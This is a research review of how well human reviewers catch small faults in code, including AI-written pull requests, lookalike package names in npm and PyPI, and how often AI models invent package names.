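Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name partly determines how much attention it gets. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after they accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

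Reviewers also pay less attention to each file when a pull request contains more of them. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) estimate in *Does Order Matter?* that each additional file lowers the odds that a given file receives any comment by about 8.7%. If a file in a five-file change had a 20% chance of a comment, the same file in a 15-file change would have a chance of about 9%.

It is harder to tell whether these neglected files contain more undiscovered bugs. Rahman and colleagues followed 756,814 files and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and missed bugs was close to zero (0.02). But the measure is crude enough that it could easily hide a real effect of position.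 It identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the programmer's description, and the later fix may have nothing to do with the lines in the earlier review.

Oddly, in the same data, more than 60% of files in changes of two or three files had a missed bug, compared with only 35% in changes of exactly ten files and more than 59% in changes of over 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. That is possible, but projects may also tend to make small changes to files that already cause trouble, so the result is not a good reason to make changes larger.

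The evidence on reading speed is limited because these experiments let people choose their own pace. In the experiment with the missing equals sign, people who took longer were no more likely to find either defect. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) describes a study of 220 professional programmers in which the time people needed to understand a piece of code was unrelated to the number of errors they made. Requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each change might therefore achieve little, although someone who skims will miss things.

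In research that Fregnan and colleagues review, people with a larger working memory found more of the defects whose evidence was spread over several places in the code, but memory made little difference for other defects. Even a tiny change can demand more memory, such as a wrong variable whose effect appears only in another file.

### A check that was not there

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues) reports a 2021 experiment in which 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The code used external input without checking it, and each participant saw one of two versions.

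In one version, the program inserted an employee number straight into a database query, so someone who typed SQL code in place of the number could retrieve records they should not see. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in most security textbooks. In the other version, the program multiplied the number of days of holiday an employee wanted to buy by a price without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who "bought" a negative number of days would receive money.

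After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. Anyone who had not yet found it could look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 65% (52 of 80) | 21% (14 of 66) |
| Found only after the warning | 16% (13) | 11% (7) |
| Never found | 19% (15) | 68% (45) |

The warning helped 20 people find the flaw, but 60 never found it. Most of those 60 had the code with the unchecked quantity, which they had just read and now knew was faulty. Not all of them searched again with an open mind, since eight participants said they had mistaken an ordinary bug elsewhere in the code for the vulnerability.

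The two flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy. The main difference is that SQL injection is a familiar pattern, while the multiplication looks normal until someone thinks of a negative number. Tiny deviations probably differ in the same way. A single equals sign in a C condition is a well-known source of bugs, but a plus sign that should be a minus sign looks normal.

The ordinary bug, a mishandled boundary case, was in both versions. In the first review, 52% of participants found it, and in the second, nobody did. The warning had mentioned a vulnerability, so people who looked again were presumably looking for one, not for mistakes in general. This fits the evidence from proofreading that people adjust what they check to the kind of error they expect.

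People found more of the vulnerabilities if they reviewed code more often or said they thought about security when writing code. Years of professional experience made no reliable difference.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review, and most did not immediately mention security as something they focus on. Only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concern possible security flaws, according to research that Braz and colleagues cite.

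Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether instructions could change this. They gave 150 people a 160-line Java change for registering website users. Its two flaws were an error message that copied users' personal data into a log file and password protection that used MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. They gave one group no special instructions and told the other three to focus on security. Two of those three also got a checklist, one with 22 questions and the other with seven, all relevant to the change.

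| Instructions | Found the data in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security (41) | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, long checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, short checklist (41) | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to focus on security raised the combined detection rate for the two flaws from 12% to 54%. The checklists made no statistically significant difference beyond that, even though both had questions that pointed towards the flaws. The groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit. Still, 32 of the 76 people with a checklist said it had helped, another case in which people's impressions were a poor guide to their performance.

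A checklist can remind people to look at something, but they still have to know what is wrong with it. One participant said they had considered MD5 during the review and thought it was a good choice. Others admitted they had read the checklist only after finishing the review, or not at all.

These detection rates were reported without false alarm rates, so it is unclear whether the instruction made people better at recognising flaws or just more willing to object. An earlier experiment that Braz and colleagues cite suggests that willingness matters. Thirty hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as one would expect if they differed partly in how willing they were to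 report a flaw.

Asking reviewers to focus on security takes almost no effort, so teams have little reason not to try it. But participants saw the request only once, just before a change that contained flaws. A reviewer who sees the same request above every pull request, nearly all of them harmless, may soon stop noticing it.

Reviewers also have to be asked to look for the right thing. People looking for security flaws will examine passwords and database queries, but they may not think to compare a package name with the original or check which way a comparison sign points. More specific reminders may help. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers saw an earlier comment pointing out one bug. When it was a kind of bug that people don't usually look for, the comment made reviewers more likely to find others like it and didn't make them overlook other kinds. Nobody appears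 to have tried this with reminders to check single characters.

### Where programmers look

Eye-tracking research summarised by Hauser et al. (2024) shows that people mostly read prose in a straight line but read code that way only to a limited extent, and experts less so than novices. In the best-known study, about 80% of novices' eye movements followed the order of the text when they read prose and 70% when they read code, compared with 60% for experts reading code. A later replication also found that students read code less linearly than prose, but it found no difference between novices and more experienced students. *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?*, a 2020 study of the same question, therefore describes the original results as partially corroborated.

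Programmers jump around when they read code because a program doesn't run from top to bottom. A reader who sees a function's name may go to its definition, then return. The reader may only glance at lines outside that path.

Programmers look longer at some parts of code than at others, according to two studies reviewed by Fregnan and colleagues. Abid, Bryant and colleagues tracked the eyes of five experts and 13 novices as they summarised parts of large Java projects. Participants looked most often and longest at calls, where the code uses another function, followed by the statements that control which lines run and the first lines of functions, which give their names and inputs. Al Madi and colleagues found that people look longer at rare names and long names. Theories of reading predict this, and by the same reasoning a comparison sign should get little time of its own.

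Programmers also appear to put less effort into later copies of a repeated piece of code. AI models often write repetitive code, such as a series of nearly identical checks on the fields of a form. A reviewer could easily miss a single wrong name in the last check.

Most of these participants were trying to understand the code, so reviewers looking for faults may look at more of the symbols. Where people look is also only a rough guide to what they understand. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) describes a study in which coloured backgrounds changed how novices' eyes moved over the code but did not significantly improve their understanding. The paper also notes that studies disagree about most differences between experts and novices, apart from the finding that experts read less linearly.

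### Small patterns that programmers misread

Programmers can misunderstand even a short piece of code they are looking at directly. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, call the smallest patterns that cause such mistakes "atoms of confusion". They collected candidates from a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs and asked 73 people to work out what short pieces of code would print. Each piece with a suspect pattern was paired with a plainer one that did the same thing. For 15 of the 19 patterns, people made significantly more errors on the code with the pattern than on the plainer version. In a second experiment, 43 people made more errors on longer programs that contained the patterns.

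Langhout and Aniche repeated the first experiment in Java with 132 students. Seven of the 14 patterns led to more errors, by factors of 2.7 to 56.

Several of these patterns differ from ordinary code by only a character or two:

- In C and Java, `013` means 11, because a leading zero tells the compiler to read the digits in base eight.
- `V1 = V2++` copies the old value of V2 and then adds one to V2, whereas `V1 = ++V2` adds one first and copies the new value.
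- In a loop inside another loop, the inner loop may advance the outer loop's counter instead of its own. The names can differ by a single visible character, as in V1 and V2.

The third pattern resembles the Unicode Consortium's example with a Cyrillic i, except that the reviewer can see which counter the code uses and has to notice that it is the wrong one. Similar names make this harder, and loop counters often have one-letter names.

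Such patterns are far too common to be suspicious in themselves. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted one every 23 lines, on average, in 14 large C and C++ projects. A tool that marked them all would add about 43 marks to a 1,000-line change. The evidence that they cause bugs is mixed. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) found that programmers fixing bugs in C and C++ were 1.25 times more likely to remove one than programmers making other changes. But Shi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *Reevaluating the Defect Proneness of Atoms of Confusion in Java Systems*, found no effect on defects in open-source Java projects.

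Reviewers who object to a confusing line may not get it changed. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a survey in which most programmers agreed that certain patterns were confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite code that worked. Another AI model may not be an ideal second reader for these lines. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* describes research in which patterns that confused people also tended to be hard for language models to predict.

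### Failing to see and failing to understand

A reviewer who approves a faulty line may have overlooked the fault, or may have read the line correctly and misjudged its effect. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, tried to separate these two causes by having five students and nine professional programmers each talk through eight short pieces of code. The students gave 14 of the 17 wrong answers.

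In 16 of the 17 cases, the programmer did not know a rule, had it wrong or had borrowed it from another programming language. Lapses of attention contributed to four cases but were the only cause in one. In one of the four, a student mistook a single equals sign for a double one, but also did not know what a comma did in the same code. In the case caused by inattention alone, a professional worked out two values correctly and then gave them in the wrong order. The researchers admit that calling this a lapse of attention was partly a guess.

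Lapses are probably more common in real reviews. The code samples in these experiments averaged four lines, and participants had to work through each sample, so they had little chance to skip the line that mattered.

Some programmers also reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. One believed that "and" and "or" have equal precedence in C, a mistake that happened not to change the result. A reviewer may likewise approve a correct line without understanding it, then approve a slightly altered version for the same reason.

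In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who had received no security instructions explained why they had missed the flaws. Of those who missed the data in the log, nine said they had been concentrating on something else, six had overlooked the code and four lacked the knowledge. Of those who missed MD5, ten lacked the knowledge, five had been concentrating on something else and four had made a wrong assumption about the code. People gave these reasons after seeing the answer, so the reasons may not be accurate, but they suggest that the balance between inattention and lack of knowledge depends on the flaw. A reviewer can read the three characters "MD5" correctly and still see nothing wrong.

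A reminder, a better file order or a mark beside the line can help a reviewer who would otherwise overlook a fault, but one who doesn't know the rule it breaks needs training or a colleague who knows it. Neither approach helps with a perfect homoglyph, and to catch a lookalike dependency, the reviewer still has to look up the package.

Some reviewers may have missed the missing equals sign because they misread the operator, while others may have read "greater than 2" correctly but not compared it with the comment. The experiment can't show how many reviewers made each mistake. An automatic test that checks the discount for a customer at level 2 would expose the fault in both cases, if someone writes the test from the rule and not from the code.

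## Studies of how people review AI-written code

When reviewers know that an AI model wrote the code, they may trust it more because it looks tidy, or check it harder because they expect mistakes. Researchers have found some evidence of both. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people notice a tiny deviation in AI-written code, and few have measured whether they notice errors of any size.

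### Longer looks at labelled code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) put false AI labels on human-written code to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code. Their 32 participants worked at 20 software organisations and had an average of seven years of experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Some passages carried a highlighted comment that named a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Other participants saw the same passages without the comment.

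Eye tracking showed that people looked longer at labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they normally spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short, simple passages.

The length of the eyes' jumps did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close reading, so they conclude that people spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, although many said in interviews that they had. However, the jumps would be the same length whether someone read a passage once or read it twice in the same way, and the second reading might catch something the first missed.

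The extra time may also have come mostly from using the prompt in the label, rather than from distrust of AI. Fourteen participants used the prompt to understand the code or to check that the code did what the prompt asked. People who saw the unlabelled version had no prompt.

It is unknown whether the extra time helped anyone find a fault, because the researchers did not count how many faults people found. They had planted faults in all four files, such as wrong variables and wrong function calls, but only to make the task realistic. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

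The label did change what some people looked for. Twenty participants said they had applied the same standards to all the code, and the other 12 said they had adjusted theirs. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and paid more attention to style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. Proofreaders mostly check for the kinds of error they expect, so a reviewer who expects an AI model to get the logic right may be more likely to miss a reversed comparison sign.

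Khojah and colleagues built on two earlier eye-tracking experiments. In 2020, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when a patch, or proposed fix, supposedly came from a machine. In 2024, Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Students who knew that AI had written the code searched it more and looked back and forth more often between code and comments. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), they also did better on some measures of performance.

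That modestly supports labelling AI-written code, especially as people are poor at recognising it themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study, apparently the same one, of 28 developers who could not reliably identify AI-written code without help.

### Judgements of the code and its author

Some earlier research suggested that reviewers judge code or its author more harshly when they think AI was involved. In a 2020 brain-imaging study by Huang and colleagues, participants rejected patches more often when the patches were labeled as machine-written. At a large Chinese technology company studied by Gai and colleagues (2025), reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. Reviewers who had adopted AI themselves showed almost no such bias.

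*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft, where 98% of the 447 participants used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. The description of each change stated whether the author had used AI, and a job title presented the author as a junior or principal engineer.

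Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how people rated the code or its author, though some participants may have overlooked the one-sentence disclosure. The author's job title had a small effect. People rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when a principal engineer had supposedly written it.

*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2024, that found no effect of the code author's seniority on ratings. In the experiment, 37 students each reviewed six bug fixes to a Java charting program, labeled with the author's seniority and the urgency of the fix. Students may care less about job titles than professionals do.

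Marking a fix as high priority also made the students spend more time on it without clearly improving their judgement. They spent about 7.5 minutes on high-priority fixes and 6.8 minutes on low-priority ones, and rated the high-priority fixes as better overall. They gave the right answer for 70% of the high-priority fixes and 63% of the low-priority ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

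None of these fixes was labeled as AI-written, but the results on seniority matter for AI-written code because people usually submit it under their own names. If a senior engineer submits code that a model wrote, reviewers may assume it reflects the engineer's skill, even if the engineer has barely read it.

Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision labelled as human-written or AI-written, which comes closer than ratings to measuring whether people let faulty code through. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues, the label made no statistically supported difference, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The code's complexity may therefore matter more than who reviewers think wrote it.

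In the Microsoft experiment, three of the four pieces of code contained between two and four planted bugs, but the researchers reported only how many comments participants left, not how many bugs they found. Some participants left no comments even on the code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

### How often people catch an AI model's mistakes

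The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program with an error if a required condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, had written about the function's result. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct. About half were incorrect.

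The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Treating incorrect assertions as targets gives a hit rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, so sensitivity (d′) is about 0.6 and the criterion c is about 0.3. People who proofread sentences for swapped letters had a d′ of 2.5 to 3. The programmers leaned towards accepting assertions, but their main difficulty was telling correct assertions from incorrect ones.

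One example in the paper shows how small such a mistake can be. The function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The assertion goes through all pairs of numbers except those excluded by the condition `i != j`, which means "i is not equal to j". Because i and j stand for the numbers, not their positions in the list, the condition excludes two separate entries with the same value, which are as close together as numbers can be. It looks like the usual way to avoid comparing a number with itself. In the experiment, 18% of the people who judged an incorrect assertion for this function recognised that it was wrong.

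People rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Those who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. This does not prove that slowing down helps, since people who suspect a fault may need time to confirm it. When ten other programmers talked through their reasoning, they often tested a suspicion by thinking of an input that would break the assertion.

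Plain-English explanations did not help overall. People judged assertions less accurately when the explanation left out part of what the assertion checked than when the explanation was exact. They were also more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none. AI-written code routinely comes with an explanation, so a reviewer who reads the explanation first could feel more confident without having checked anything.

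The programmers also rejected too many correct assertions, so making them more distrustful would not necessarily solve the problem. For one function, only 18% of them accepted the correct assertion.

The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it cannot show that people made these errors because an AI model wrote the assertions. The mistakes in the assertions were also the models' own, and nobody had tried to hide them.

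People also seem to trust AI too much while writing code with it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. In another experiment, by Serafini and colleagues, developers often accepted insecure suggestions from an AI model, including MD5, the outdated method that many code reviewers had also missed. Reminders about security reduced the use of insecure code.

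Bappy and colleagues watched professional engineers do security-related programming tasks with AI. None mentioned security in their first request to the model, not even those who had just discussed the relevant risks in an interview. The researchers conclude that developers now think about security mainly when they review code rather than when they write it. If so, reviewers have to catch more problems than they did before.

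Giving reviewers an AI-written review to start from may not help much either. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), professionals reviewed code that was not AI-written and found a median of 50% of the planted problems, with or without a review from GPT-4. Those who received one mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. The paper recommends that people finish their own review before they see the model's. One planted fault was a number conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16, but the results do not include a separate detection rate for it.

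### What developers say they check

Most developers say they do not thoroughly read all AI-written code before running it. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% said they thoroughly read every line first. The share was 10% to 13% among those with up to seven years of experience and at least 50% among those with eight or more. Some of the others may read the code after running it but before merging it, so the figure does not show how much code goes into use unread.

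All but one of the 116 people had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully reported fewer such cases (a correlation of −0.53). Careful reading may well prevent bugs, but people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer of their mistakes.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request if doubts remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

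The practitioners also accepted different evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55% considered it enough to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for human-written ones, and fewer were satisfied by test coverage. They have some reason to doubt the tests, which the same model may have written. But their own reasoning may be a weak substitute. The programmers who judged assertions also had to reason through the code, and they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

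Other developers say they make no distinction. In *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), 40% of survey participants said they reviewed AI-generated code differently from human code. A similar share, 12 of 32 participants, changed their standards in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues. Even participants who said they had not changed their standards tended to glance at the label, so self-reports don't fully describe what people do.

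### What happens to AI-written pull requests

GitHub records show what people did with AI-written changes, but they are hard to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, which are AI models that can carry out whole programming tasks. All came from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had one by a person.

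These figures suggest that people let most AI-written code through unread, but human changes often get no review either. In projects with both kinds of pull request, the results were similar:

| Recorded review | Written by an AI agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 41% | 35% |
| By at least one person | 30% | 31% |

People took part in AI-written and human-written pull requests about equally often, but about 26% of their comments on the AI-written ones were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% on the human-written ones. Comments do not reliably show whether anyone inspected the code, because some of the remaining ones were as brief as "thanks", and a person can read a change and merge it without writing anything.

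Review habits also seem to have changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones.

However, many of these reviews were not independent. For 40% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 22%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI-written changes get more independent review than human ones if this developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

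Yu and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. As individual reviewers gained experience with AI-written pull requests, they approved more of them and commented less. Both findings could be true if people now review a larger share of AI-written changes but look at each one less closely. A tiny malicious change would then be more likely to get through review.

The share of changes without human comment also depends on which changes researchers choose and how they count comments. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 500 stars. Projects merged 61% of them, and only 11% had no comment from a person. More popular projects may supervise agents more closely, and a comment anywhere in the discussion may be easier to find than a formal review.

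Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged AI-written pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less, even per changed line. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports faster merging, but with more comments and fewer changed lines on average. Most of these differences were negligible with all agents combined. Results from other studies conflict on whether AI-written changes are larger or smaller than human ones, so there is no reliable general figure for how much code a reviewer has to review at once.

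Fast merging does not necessarily mean careless review, since some of the changes may be simple and the developer who requested the code may be waiting to merge it. In a study of 278,790 review conversations, Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers sometimes go through more rounds of discussion when AI wrote the code.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the main predictors of merging, for both human and AI-written changes. This need not be bias, since established contributors may submit better code. But along with the Microsoft experiment, it suggests that a fault is more likely to get through if it is submitted under a trusted name.

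### The missing experiment

Surveys, eye tracking and repository records don't show whether the reviewer noticed the fault, which is what matters most for tiny deviations. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of fatigue and over-reliance on automation among people who review AI-written pull requests. These studies would be more useful if they also counted the faults reviewers found.

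A suitable experiment would give professional reviewers AI-written changes, most of them without faults. A few would contain a wrong operator, a homoglyph or a lookalike dependency, and the reviewers would not know how many or what kind. The researchers would report hits and false alarms separately for each kind of fault. They could also label only some of the changes as AI-written, to test whether the extra seconds people spend on labelled code help them find more faults.

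An experiment with realistically rare faults would need a very large number of reviews. Butler and colleagues collected 1,788, more than most experiments of this kind. If one change in 100 had contained a tiny fault, their participants would have seen only about 18 faults. With so few, a measured detection rate of 50% could be off by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. Planting faults more often would give a more precise figure, but people catch a larger share of faults when faults are common, so the figure would probably overstate the share they catch in everyday review.

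## Package registry measurements and recorded incidents

Package registries and incident reports show how common tiny deviations are outside the laboratory, how long they last and who eventually notices them, which the experiments cannot show. Lookalike names are very common but mostly harmless. Leading AI models still invent about 4% of the package names they write. In the best-known incidents, people usually discovered the change by some means other than careful reading.

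### How common lookalike names are

In early 2019, npm held about 800,000 packages, and 326,000 pairs of them had names that differed by a single character. Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues (2019) counted these pairs in *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* and found that they were mostly due to crowding among short names. There are only 17,576 combinations of three lowercase English letters, and packages had already taken nearly 8,000 three-character names. About 95% of three-character names were one character away from another package's name, as were 71% of five-character names and 16% of ten-character names, so a reviewer who distrusted every such name would distrust most short ones.

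Longer names seemed more promising, so the researchers checked by hand 100 of the 27,000 pairs in which both names had at least ten characters. They judged 89 harmless, nine suspicious and one malicious, and could not decide about the last. The malicious package was a near copy of a program for playing an online game, altered to send players to a different server. One malicious pair in 100 would mean about 270 among the 27,000, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from fewer than ten to more than 1,000.

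*Beyond Typosquatting* describes a larger search of npm in April 2022, when the registry had 1.8 million packages. The search found about 276,000 little-used packages with names that people could confuse with those of popular ones. Public records listed 278 of these as malicious, or 0.1%, compared with 0.027% of packages without a confusable name. Packages with confusable names were therefore nearly four times as likely to be known threats, but a reviewer who objected to every such name would flag about 1,000 packages for each known malicious one.

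The true share of dangerous packages may be higher, because a package can be harmless when someone checks it and turn malicious later. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) found that in 32 of 240 confirmed attacks on npm users (13%), the attacker added the malicious code at least five days after publishing the package. The team also examined 601 packages with suspicious names in which earlier researchers had found no malware, and judged 137 (23%) to be probable future threats. They based this on descriptions, version histories and maintainers, and one researcher classified most of the packages alone. The 0.1% and 23% estimates differ so much largely because the first counts known malware and the second counts apparent intent.

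Malicious packages of every kind are rare among new uploads. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports that a detection program checked 91,949 packages from PyPI over a 37-day trial and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or about one in 1,000 packages. Players of the baggage-screening game missed most items this rare. Reviewers probably encounter malicious packages even less often, since most of the dependencies they see are well established.

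Nobody has a reliable count of malicious open source packages. The security company Sonatype counted more than 454,000 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. ReversingLabs counted just over 10,000 for the same year, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). The two companies must be counting different things, and both sell protection against malicious packages.

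### What the misleading names look like

Most misleading package names contain no lookalike characters. *Beyond Typosquatting* classified only eight of 1,232 documented attacks as relying on them. More than half of the attacks (722) came from a single campaign that changed only separators, such as hyphens and underscores, in the names of packages on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language.

Homoglyphs are rare partly because PyPI and npm accept only basic Latin letters, digits and a few punctuation marks in new package names, so an attacker cannot register a name with a Cyrillic letter. Lookalikes within the basic set are still possible. *typosquatting in package managers* lists three registered near-copies of lodash, a popular JavaScript package: lodas, lodah and 1odash, which begins with the digit 1.

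Of the 4,309 malicious imitations in Sonatype's *Beyond Typosquatting Attacks* (2026), 91% had plausible variants of real names, such as a trusted name with "plugin", "config" or "sdk" added. Only 9% had misspelled names. Popular tools have many legitimate add-ons with names like these variants, often written by people other than the tool's developers.

The proportions depend heavily on which campaigns a dataset includes, as the Ruby example shows. But they suggest that even a perfect letter-by-letter check of names would miss most imitations, because those names contain no misspelling.

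### How long lookalikes stay available

In December 2018, someone uploaded a package called jeIlyfish to PyPI. It imitated jellyfish, a library for comparing text, but its name had a capital I in place of the first lowercase l. In many fonts the two names look the same. The package tried to steal the keys that developers use to log in to other computers, and it stayed on PyPI for nearly a year.

According to the news site Security Affairs, a second package, python3-dateutil, appeared in late November 2019 and contained no malicious code of its own, but loaded jeIlyfish. Someone reviewing a change that added python3-dateutil would not have seen the misspelled name unless they also looked at that package's code or dependencies. The developer Lukas Martini reported both packages in December 2019, and PyPI removed them the same day.

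Another lookalike, fabrice, lasted much longer. Its name is one letter longer than that of the popular library fabric. It appeared on PyPI in March 2021, stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service, and was still available when the security company Socket reported it in November 2024 (The Hacker News, *Stealing AWS Keys*, 2024). By then it had more than 37,000 downloads, about one for every 5,400 of fabric's more than 202 million.

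Older collections suggest that long delays in reporting malicious packages used to be common. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) covers malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019. They were available for a mean of 209 days and a median of 67 days before anyone reported them publicly. In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020), a fifth of the malicious packages had lasted more than 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. Both collections include attacks that did not rely on a lookalike name.

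Registries now act quickly once they know about a problem. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). But these times are measured from when someone files a report, and fabrice had gone more than three and a half years without a report that led to its removal. When a package has few users, few people might notice something wrong.

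Download counts are a poor measure of how many people installed a package by mistake. Automatic build systems download the same package repeatedly, and some downloads come from researchers and from programs that copy the whole registry. In 2017, an attacker uploaded 40 imitations to npm, including crossenv, which lacks the hyphen of the real package cross-env. npm estimated that only about 50 developers had installed one by mistake in the 12 days they were available, according to Vaidya and colleagues. By contrast, *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) describes a researcher who uploaded imitations to several registries as a test and recorded around 45,000 downloads over several months.

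### How often AI models invent package names

When an AI model invents a package name, the code fails with an error until someone registers that name. After that, it installs whatever that person uploaded. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces public warnings about the risk to 2023. The name "slopsquatting" came from a conversation between Nesbitt and Seth Larson in April 2025.

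*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from installation commands in the answers, and by asking the models which packages the code needed and which might help with the original task. They then compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm. On average, at least 5.2% of the names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

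When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented package name, about 45% of the names came back every time. An attacker could therefore find likely names by asking a model ordinary programming questions, whereas random mistakes would be hard to predict and exploit.

Those models are now out of date. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026, and in November checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. These rates are similar to those of the best commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones, so the old gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models.

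Smaller open models, which people can run on their own computers, do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared small and larger versions of several of them across several programming languages:

| Models | Share of package names that were invented |
|---|---|
| Commercial models, 2024 (Spracklen and colleagues) | 5.2% on average |
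| Open models, 2024 (Spracklen and colleagues) | 21.7% on average |
| Five leading models, April 2026 (Churilov) | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Larger versions of small open models (*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*) | 18% to 28% |
| Smallest versions of the same models (*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*) | 38% to 48% |

The studies used different prompts and languages, so only large differences in the table are meaningful. Churilov's figures are for models that wrote code without looking anything up. An AI agent that searches the registry or tries to install a package would discover if its name is unregistered. Models released since April may have different rates.

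The five models in Churilov's experiment had 104 invented package names in common, and these accounted for about 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Of the 104 names, 54 were one character away from a registered package's name, although some of that closeness must be coincidence because PyPI and npm have about five million registered names.

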